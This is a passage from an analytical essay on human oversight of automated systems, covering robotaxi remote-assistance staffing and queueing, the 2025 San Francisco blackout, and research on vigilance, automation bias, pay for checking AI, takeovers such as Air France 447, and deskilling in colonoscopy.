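The *offered load* is the amount of work that arrives, measured in the number of people it would keep constantly busy. It equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the average number of hours each one takes. For example, 1,500 requests an hour at one minute each make 25 hours of work every hour, so the offered load is 25 people.

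Twenty-five agents would not be enough, though, because requests arrive at random, and an agent who is idle at five past the hour can't use that time to answer a request that comes at ten past. With exactly 25 agents, the queue would tend to grow without limit. *Utilisation*, the share of their time that agents are busy, is the offered load divided by the number of agents, and it has to stay below 100%.

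The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how far below while studying telephone exchanges in the 1910s. His waiting formula, known as *Erlang C*, gives the chance that a new request finds every agent busy:

chance of waiting = X / (X + S)

Here a is the offered load and c is the number of agents. X is (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a), and S is the sum of a^k / k! for every whole number k from 0 to c − 1. Each term in S is the relative likelihood that k requests are in progress, which leaves at least one agent free. X is the total relative likelihood of all the cases in which no agent is free. The average wait is the chance of waiting multiplied by the average handling time and divided by c − a.

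For an offered load of 25 and one-minute requests, the formula gives these results:

| Agents | Utilisation | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 | 96% | 78% | 47 seconds |
| 28 | 89% | 46% | 9 seconds |
| 30 | 83% | 25% | 3 seconds |
| 35 | 71% | 4% | 0.2 seconds |

Increasing the number of agents from 26 to 30 cuts the average wait by more than 90%. It also leaves agents idle for a sixth of their time, which may look like waste to someone reviewing costs.

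Large pools of agents are more efficient than small ones. If the company split its 30 agents into two teams of 15, each handling half of the requests, 40% of requests would have to wait and the average wait would triple to about 10 seconds. One team would sometimes have a queue while the other had agents free. This is a good reason to serve many cities from one centre.

A company also needs more agents on its payroll than it has on duty at any one time. May Mobility, a driverless shuttle company, gives its remote agents 80 minutes of breaks in each shift of eight and a quarter hours. At that rate, keeping 30 seats occupied takes about 36 people on shift. Keeping one seat occupied day and night takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, before accounting for holidays and sickness.

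Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently, meaning that one car's trouble doesn't make another's more likely. Under this assumption, a service that averages 1,500 requests an hour will nearly always receive between 1,400 and 1,600. Pooling works because the peaks of some cars coincide with the lulls of others. But if one event causes trouble for every car in a city, the requests peak together, and a larger pool just has more cars in the queue. The outages at Incheon and Changi caused the same kind of simultaneous peak at airport counters.

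### Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in American cities. When a car's software classifies a situation as ambiguous, it sends a request for help, and the system assigns the request to a free remote agent certified for that type. The agents do not monitor the cars for trouble themselves.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the tasks range from checking whether a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent cannot steer or brake, and the software decides whether to act on her advice. For example, it will delay a proposed manoeuvre if a cyclist is about to enter the path. The agent takes seconds on average to answer, and the software has usually settled the question before she does. She then returns to the pool.

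Waymo's Event Response Team, a separate group in the United States, deals with collisions, police and tow trucks. If a car has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, team members can also prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had done this only in training.

Waymo's cars may ask for more context even when the software could confidently proceed, so the company has in effect set a low threshold for passing cases to people. This is sensible while human agents are available, since a second opinion takes a few seconds of someone's time.

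Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Agents can take only the types of request they are certified for, so they are not quite a single pool.

The company was providing over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour on average. Seventy agents working without pause have a combined 4,200 minutes in an hour, so they could have spent at most about 1¾ minutes per ride on average. The true figure is probably well below that.

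It is hard to be more precise without knowing how often people intervene. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to disclose this, and argues that the public needs it to judge how autonomous the cars are. Waymo considers the figures a trade secret, and argues that a raw count of requests would mislead because the software resolves most of them by itself. This is a fair point about raw counts, but it's no reason to withhold how often a car had to wait for an answer, which is the number that matters for staffing.

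Waymo tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to decide how many agents to schedule. That should work well when demand follows its usual pattern.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases they also sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

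The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). According to the company's filing to California's regulators the following month (Waymo, 2026), some signals were out by noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

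Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of those stops the car drove on, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Some of the cars were stuck in traffic rather than stopped at a dark signal. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) describes more than 1,500 robotaxis stalling, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

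Still, SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 instances. One ambulance was held up for 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters, so the people trying to move a stalled car had to wait.

The rates in this example are assumed, not Waymo's. Suppose a fleet normally sends 1,500 one-minute requests an hour, enough to keep 25 agents constantly busy. If a blackout multiplies the requests by eight, to 12,000 an hour, the company needs 200 agents. With only 30 on duty, it can clear 30 requests a minute while 200 arrive. After ten minutes, 1,700 requests are queued, and the newest will wait almost an hour.

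A real queue would stop growing sooner, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send more requests, but the car is standing in the road while it waits. If the company kept 200 agents on duty all year to avoid this, they would be busy an eighth of the time on a normal day.

Waymo's letter to Markey emphasises that its software remains in control and usually resolves its own queries. On 20 December it did not resolve all of them, and cars that had to wait for confirmation stopped because of the delay, even though nobody was driving them remotely. A service can therefore depend on its agents even when they don't control the vehicles.

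Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timing supports his view, since lights had been out for about five hours before the surge, and Waymo took almost another hour to suspend the service. But the software contributed too, because it sent requests for confirmation that Waymo later decided were largely unnecessary.

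### Handling a surge without more agents

Waymo's main remedies reduce the number of requests. It now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can act earlier. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there request fewer confirmations.

Asking less often may mean accepting more errors to save agents' time. The blackout marker should avoid that tradeoff. When a car detects a dark signal on a normal day, its cameras may have missed a light. Information about a blackout makes that kind of error less likely, so the car can proceed under the same threshold as before. This works only for emergencies that somebody has anticipated, and an earthquake or a flood would raise different questions.

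Another way to reduce requests is to take cars off the road. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time, and will make fewer cars available, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre if necessary. Waymo eventually suspended its service, but cars have to get through the same dark intersections to reach a depot or parking place, so it helps to start withdrawing them early.

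Agents also need to be able to handle cars in the right order. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis in the blackout were blocking one another. Freeing the cars at the back achieves nothing if the one in front can't move, and a queue that treats each request as a separate problem won't account for this.

Regulators have done little about staffing so far. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the San Francisco blackout showed the need to regulate remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). A paper by the law professor Matthew Wansley and others, quoted in Smart Cities Dive, proposes that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. These would test whether companies have enough agents and how quickly they decide to suspend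 service, which can't be judged on an ordinary day.

San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout when it objected to Waymo's expansion in California. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams and procedures. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the expansion in August and found the transit agency's objections outside the scope of the review. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for whether the cars drive safely. At a hearing in San Francisco in March, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of agents to cars or to say when they would be able to respond faster.

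Meanwhile the fleet is growing. By August 2026, Waymo was putting cars in 15 American cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) said the cars still ran into situations they had no scripted response for. In October, Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) put the fleet at roughly 4,000 and cited a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo aimed to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

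February's figure of 70 agents seems to be the latest made public. At the same ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470. To serve them with 70, Waymo would have to reduce the work per car by 85%. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially and that it expects them to keep falling, so it probably won't need to hire in proportion. But a low average doesn't limit the size of a surge, and a company that has cut its staff to match the average has fewer people available when many cars need help at once.

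### When the remote agent is wrong

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a collision.

These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent replied, so the mistake was not unique to remote assistance.

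This is the person's chance of error, q, in the handover rule. The car was right to stop, and asking for help made the outcome worse. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice, and his office's report argues that this incident casts doubt on that claim.

The assurance is more believable for some advice than for other advice. If an agent proposes a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. But if the car sends a request because its software can't determine whether a bus has its signals on, it has little basis for rejecting the agent's answer. A safer design might require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that could be a school bus. This would double the work for those requests, but they should be few, and an error could do very serious harm.

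Markey asks in his report whether the agent lacked an American driving licence, or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. According to the NTSB, the agent was in Novi, Michigan, which makes both explanations less likely. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Both delays are short compared with the time a school bus spends at a stop.

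Remote assistance does not explain the whole problem either. Waymo recalled over 3,000 cars in December 2025 to correct how their software behaved around school buses. On 9 November 2026, the federal road-safety regulator began to examine whether that fix had worked, because most of the violations came after the recall. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March.

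### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, lets its remote operators do more. Like Waymo's agents, they wait for requests, and they can advise the car or give it a new destination. They can also nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards and, if everything else has failed, drive it themselves. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph.

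Remote driving lets an operator move a stuck car without waiting for a tow truck or a firefighter. In the San Francisco blackout, that might have cleared the way for the ambulance sooner. But driving a car occupies an operator for the whole manoeuvre, whereas answering a question takes seconds. A fleet that needed a lot of remote driving in an emergency would therefore run out of operators faster. Remote driving is also more sensitive to connection delays.

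Some evidence of the risks comes from five collisions that Tesla reported to the federal regulator, each after a remote operator had taken control. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026) cites the count from the website Electrek. The cars hit a parked SUV, a rubbish container, a tree stump, a metal fence and a construction barrier. Speeds were published for four of the collisions, and the highest was 9 mph.

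Five is a small number, and operators take over only when a car is already stuck, often in a tight space. These are some of the hardest cases in the service, so a few minor collisions are unsurprising. We can't tell whether operators do this well without knowing how many times they have taken control, which Tesla has not disclosed. Its letter lists two remote centres, in Austin and Palo Alto, but doesn't give the number of operators at either. *Robotaxi au Texas* (Tesla Mag, 2026) counts 1,302 Tesla robotaxis registered in Texas alone on 11 November 2026, up from 739 a month earlier, though some may not have been in service.

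## Watching an automated system and taking over from it

Waymo's remote agents wait for a car to send them a question. Other human fallbacks, such as airline pilots, also have to watch for problems that the system doesn't report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these kinds of oversight. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. In error detection, she has to spot a bad output herself and decide whether to override it.

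People can fail at this work because they don't notice a problem, because they trust the machine's answer over their own doubts, or because they don't understand the situation they have to take over. Each of these failures needs a different remedy. The pilots of the Birmingham flight noticed the unusual number of children on their load sheet but trusted the sheet anyway, so a more eye-catching display would not have helped them much.

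### Noticing rare problems

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and motivated. Mackworth imitated their work in the laboratory with a pointer that moved in regular steps, like the hand of a clock. Occasionally it made a double jump, which the observer had to report. Detections fell by about 10% in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter that applies this research to tank crews. Later experiments found similar declines in many other tasks, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

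Observers detect fewer signals the longer they watch, and much of this decline seems to come from wanting more evidence before they report one. As an observer learns that signals are rare, she becomes less willing to report a doubtful one, so she misses more signals and raises fewer false alarms. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing debate about the causes. In the recent studies it reviews, this growing caution and brief lapses of attention predict the decline more consistently than a reduced ability to distinguish signals does.

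Rotating staff helps with the decline in performance that develops during a watch. *The vigilance decrement* describes one early experiment in which observers' reactions slowed over 40 to 50 minutes and improved after an interruption. Under EU aviation security rules, screeners normally view X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes away from them.

Even a fresh observer tends to miss things that are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, a bit like X-rays of luggage. Each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

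Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The researchers also slipped the same 100 cases into the hospital's normal workload over many months, where cancer was rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the normal workload, more than twice the rate when half the cases showed cancer.

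Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested newly trained American airport security officers. The officers searched simulated bags, sometimes with few threats and no feedback, and sometimes with a threat in half of the bags and full feedback. They missed more threats when threats were rare. A period of frequent threats with full feedback seemed to help them when threats became rare again.

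An error rate of 1% would be high for a good automated system, so the people who monitor one may face a harder task than Wolfe's volunteers. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game and found that players were very bad at spotting the rarest items.

Attempts to make people search more carefully have mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several disappointing ones, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the picture they had skipped. Letting people correct hasty answers eliminated the low-prevalence effect in one experiment but helped only marginally when the search was difficult, according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*. *Low prevalence targets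 are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people disengage more often when targets are rare. This might explain why a forced delay helps so little, since people can daydream during it.

### Planting errors

Real threats are rare, so many airports add fake ones. A *threat image projection* system inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. This makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and lets managers measure screeners' performance. Because of EU rules, many airports make screeners who find too few of the fakes retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

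In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the fake threats projected into X-ray images. This may overstate how well they would find real threats, because a screener who learns to recognise the fakes can score well without getting better at finding bombs. When 51 of the screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to be visibly flawed or implausible. Some threats seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others were in implausible hiding places. They found these problems in 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

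Becker and colleagues tested whether planting extra targets helps people find the rest. Students searched displays of 12 letters for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. Students found more of those Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always had a T and showed them afterwards where it was. False alarms did not rise significantly, though they had in an earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

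The benefit was narrow, however. When students had to look for either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the planted trials. Eye tracking showed that planting drew students' eyes towards shapes like the planted letters but did not make them inspect more of the display. Planted errors therefore prepare people mainly for the kinds of error that somebody has thought to plant. For example, if an airline tested its pilots with wrong fuel figures, they might still accept a load sheet that listed too many children.

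Another option is to have a second person check every case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not lead to more cancers being found than having two people read each image. Inserting known cases could still be useful where a second reader is too expensive, but a second reader might catch a kind of error that nobody anticipated.

### Trusting the machine's answer

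*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. It can cause errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which they follow its bad advice. *Complacency* is the related habit of checking a machine too little because it usually works.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found complacency mainly where people had other tasks competing for their attention. In a typical experiment, volunteers flew a simple flight simulator by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers missed many of the system's failures, especially if the system had been consistently reliable, but did well when watching the gauges was their only job. Complacency may therefore be a sensible way to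 divide attention while the automation is working.

According to the review, experts showed both complacency and automation bias, and working in a team did not prevent automation bias. Practice and instructions did not reliably prevent either problem. Letting people experience failures during training made them check the system more, but some still followed its wrong advice.

In a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced radiologists became much less accurate. Their accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was correct to about 46% when it was wrong, while that of the least experienced fell from about 80% to about 20%.

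One remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply explaining the AI's recommendations did, but participants liked them less. Deciding first also uses up much of the time the machine was supposed to save, because a person has to work through every case.

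Deciding first could also make people too attached to their own answers. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. It seems a reviewer can be lazy about the cases she thinks are easy and stubborn about the rest. I am inclined to have reviewers decide first only in a small number of serious cases, but no single experiment settles where to draw the line.

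### Paying people to check

Some of this inattention is a reasonable response to how organisations pay for checking. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which motivating people to check an AI system costs more as the system becomes more reliable. Bastani and Cachon call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*.

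Suppose a reviewer values the time and effort of checking a case at 0.10, and her employer pays her only for the errors she catches. If 1% of cases are wrong, she has to check 100 on average to find an error, so the bonus per error must be at least 10 to make checking worthwhile. If 0.01% are wrong, she has to check 10,000, and the bonus must be at least 1,000.

The average cost to the employer is still only 0.10 per case. But a reviewer who checks 500 cases a day would wait 20 working days on average for a bonus, and would probably want extra pay for the uncertainty. The employer would also struggle to tell whether a reviewer who earned no bonus had been unlucky or idle.

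The cost rises much faster if the employer sees only whether the final answer was right and pays for right answers. Checking still improves the reviewer's chance of payment by only 0.01%, so the payment still has to be at least 1,000, but she now collects it on almost every case, including those the machine got right without her.

Yin, Su and Li prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). If pay rises linearly with accuracy and workers don't mind risk, the average payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. A more elaborate pay formula might be cheaper, but if it depends only on accuracy, the payment still grows without limit as p falls, at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1/p rises a hundredfold and its logarithm doubles.

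Their solution is to plant errors and pay a bonus for catching them. If the employer plants errors in 2% of cases, a bonus of 5 covers a check that costs 0.10, however rare the AI's own errors become. Airports do something similar with projected threats, but they penalise screeners who miss them with retraining. Under either scheme, a reviewer who can recognise the planted errors has no reason to look for others.

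There is some evidence that people behave as these models predict. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* studied recruiters who assessed résumés with AI help. According to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with a worse AI, which was right 75% of the time, were more alert and improved their own skills. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 180 participants that a different payment scheme significantly reduced overreliance on AI advice.

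Money can't solve the whole problem, though. Mackworth's radar operators had strong reasons to find submarines and still missed them. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but that how often a target appeared mattered more. The models also leave out professional pride and fear of blame, which may keep some people checking without a bonus.

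An organisation can also stop asking people to check everything. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. This policy is close to the handover rule and requires the same audits of the confident cases.

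### Understanding the situation at takeover

A person who takes over needs *situation awareness*, which the psychologist Mica Endsley defines as perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. A pilot lacks it if, for example, she reads her altitude correctly but doesn't realise that she is about to lose control.

People who control a system by hand pick up much of this as they work. According to Strauch's tribute to Bainbridge, Wickens and Kessel found that people controlling a system by hand detected failures better than people monitoring an automated version. Endsley and Kiris investigated why in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Volunteers made navigation decisions for a car journey with varying amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. Those who had worked under full automation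 then took longer to decide on their own than those who had worked by hand. They had perceived the basic facts about as well but understood them less. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively receiving decisions instead of actively working them out.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 shows how quickly a takeover can go wrong. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The account below is from the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau. Times are in UTC.

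At about 2.02 am on 1 June, the captain left the cockpit to rest. Two co-pilots remained, and the autopilot was flying the aircraft at 35,000 feet.

The autopilot disconnected at 2.10.05, after ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The automatic thrust control disconnected soon after, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One co-pilot took control and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft began to climb steeply. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said that they had lost the speeds.

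At 2.10.51, a stall warning began sounding and continued for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose. The co-pilot mostly kept the nose raised, and neither man mentioned the warning. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then started to fall.

The captain returned at about 2.11.40, by which time the aircraft was descending at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. The measured airspeed was now so low that the computers rejected the data they needed for the stall warning, and the warning stopped. Soon after 2.12, the co-pilot lowered the nose somewhat, which was the right response, but this made the data valid again and the warning came back. He had also said that he thought they were flying extremely fast.

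At about 2.13.30, the aircraft was approaching 10,000 feet, and shortly afterwards both co-pilots were moving their control sticks at the same time. The aircraft hit the Atlantic at 2.14.28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

The crew noticed immediately that the autopilot had stopped. This was a declared exception, but it came with no explanation of what was wrong or what to do. The ice disrupted the airspeed readings for only about a minute, and the BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had simply lost those readings. Trust in a machine may also have contributed, because a display that guides the pilot's movements kept disappearing and reappearing, and at times it showed nose-up commands.

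Poor situation awareness and a gap in training were both causes. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, so the takeover was difficult but possible.

### How long drivers take

Drivers taking over from an automated car can put their hands on the wheel long before they are driving well. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of a little under three seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and reacted faster when the situation was urgent.

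Takeover times vary widely around these averages. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At 70 mph, a car travels about 90 metres in three seconds and 1.25 kilometres in 40. Warnings timed to the average driver's first movement would leave many drivers too little time to understand what is happening on the road.

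### Keeping people partly in control

Intermediate automation, in which the machine does some of the work and a person still makes decisions, is meant to prevent this loss of awareness. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who kept some control lost less awareness than those under full automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014), which combined 18 experiments, similarly found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when the automation failed, particularly when the machine chose actions rather than only analysing information.

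In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning studied licensed operators in realistic nuclear power plant simulators and did not find the expected tradeoff. Simple laboratory tasks with student volunteers may exaggerate the tradeoff, or trained crews may have ways of staying informed that students lack.

Where the tradeoff exists, intermediate automation gives up some routine performance for a better response to rare failures. This is easier to justify in an aircraft, where the pilot may have only seconds to respond, than at a check-in desk.

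## How unused skills decline

A person who fully understands a situation may still fail to take over because she no longer knows how to do the job by hand. *Deskilling* is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would build or maintain it. Bainbridge expected both forms of deskilling in process plants.

To show that people have lost a skill or never acquired it, researchers have to test them without the machine, but the two claims require different studies. To show loss, researchers need to test people before they start using the machine and again later, preferably alongside a group that never used it. To show that people failed to acquire the skill, researchers need to train some beginners with the machine and others without it, then test both groups.

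People can also learn a skill wrongly by taking the machine's mistakes for correct practice, and then repeat those particular mistakes when they work alone. In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had volunteers classify images in a mock medical task, with advice from an AI system that made a systematic error. The volunteers kept making the same error after the advice stopped.

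### Pilots

Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

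A 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), found that unused skills decay faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical tasks.

Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots years earlier, so their study can't show how much anyone's skills had declined. Some pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map, just as the co-pilots of Air France 447 had never trained for the takeover they faced.

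In a simulator study, Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling was related to their recent flying experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots manually fly a precision approach in a simulator, following an exact path down to the runway. According to Gan and Gan's summary, recent practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school.

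This can be reconciled with the finding that hand-eye skills hold up well. A pilot can control an aircraft safely and still follow the flight path less accurately than a colleague who practised last week, and a test of 126 pilots can reveal differences that a test of 16 would miss.

Neither study assigned pilots to practise more or less. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand may practise more and also be better at it, and short-haul pilots, who land more often, may differ from long-haul pilots in other ways. Still, an airline should not assume that thousands of hours flown years ago will maintain a pilot's manual flying skills.

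### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious growths on the screen as she looks. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is her *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the AI was on or off on different days, according to a random schedule. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had an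 average of 27.6 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already acquired the skill.

Anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The random schedule should make patients on AI days similar to patients on other days, but it doesn't control for differences between the periods.

The patients differed somewhat between the two periods. In the second, more were men, who have more adenomas, and the median age was three years lower, which should mean fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. But the reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases, so the two groups may have differed in ways that weren't measured.

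The centres' workload changed much more, from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The best check would be how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel, but the study had no data on this.

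Doctors also knew when the AI was off. They may still have been able to recognise an adenoma as well as ever, but put in less effort because they had grown used to a prompt. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI could reduce motivation and focus. Experienced doctors also seem more likely to have changed their habits in three months than to have lost the ability to recognise adenomas. Lower effort is just as bad for the patient as lost skill, but retraining wouldn't fix it.

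In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it, compared with the original 28.4%. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group had become worse at working alone. But a heavier workload or a change in patients would also have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

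The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If all the doctors had kept their old rates, the group would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients in the second period, and the five women account for about two-thirds of that shortfall. Perhaps the women had more skill to lose. Their high starting rate may also have been partly luck, in which case it would have fallen anyway.

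*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports a further objection, published by Ahmad in 2025. Ahmad argued that if doctors had lost skill, they should have found fewer adenomas per patient and fewer advanced ones, but neither number fell significantly. The first point is weak, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, in line with the detection rate, and the study was too small to rule out chance as the explanation. The second is stronger, because the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. However, advanced adenomas are rare, and the doctors found only about 90 in both periods combined.

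### Replies and later studies

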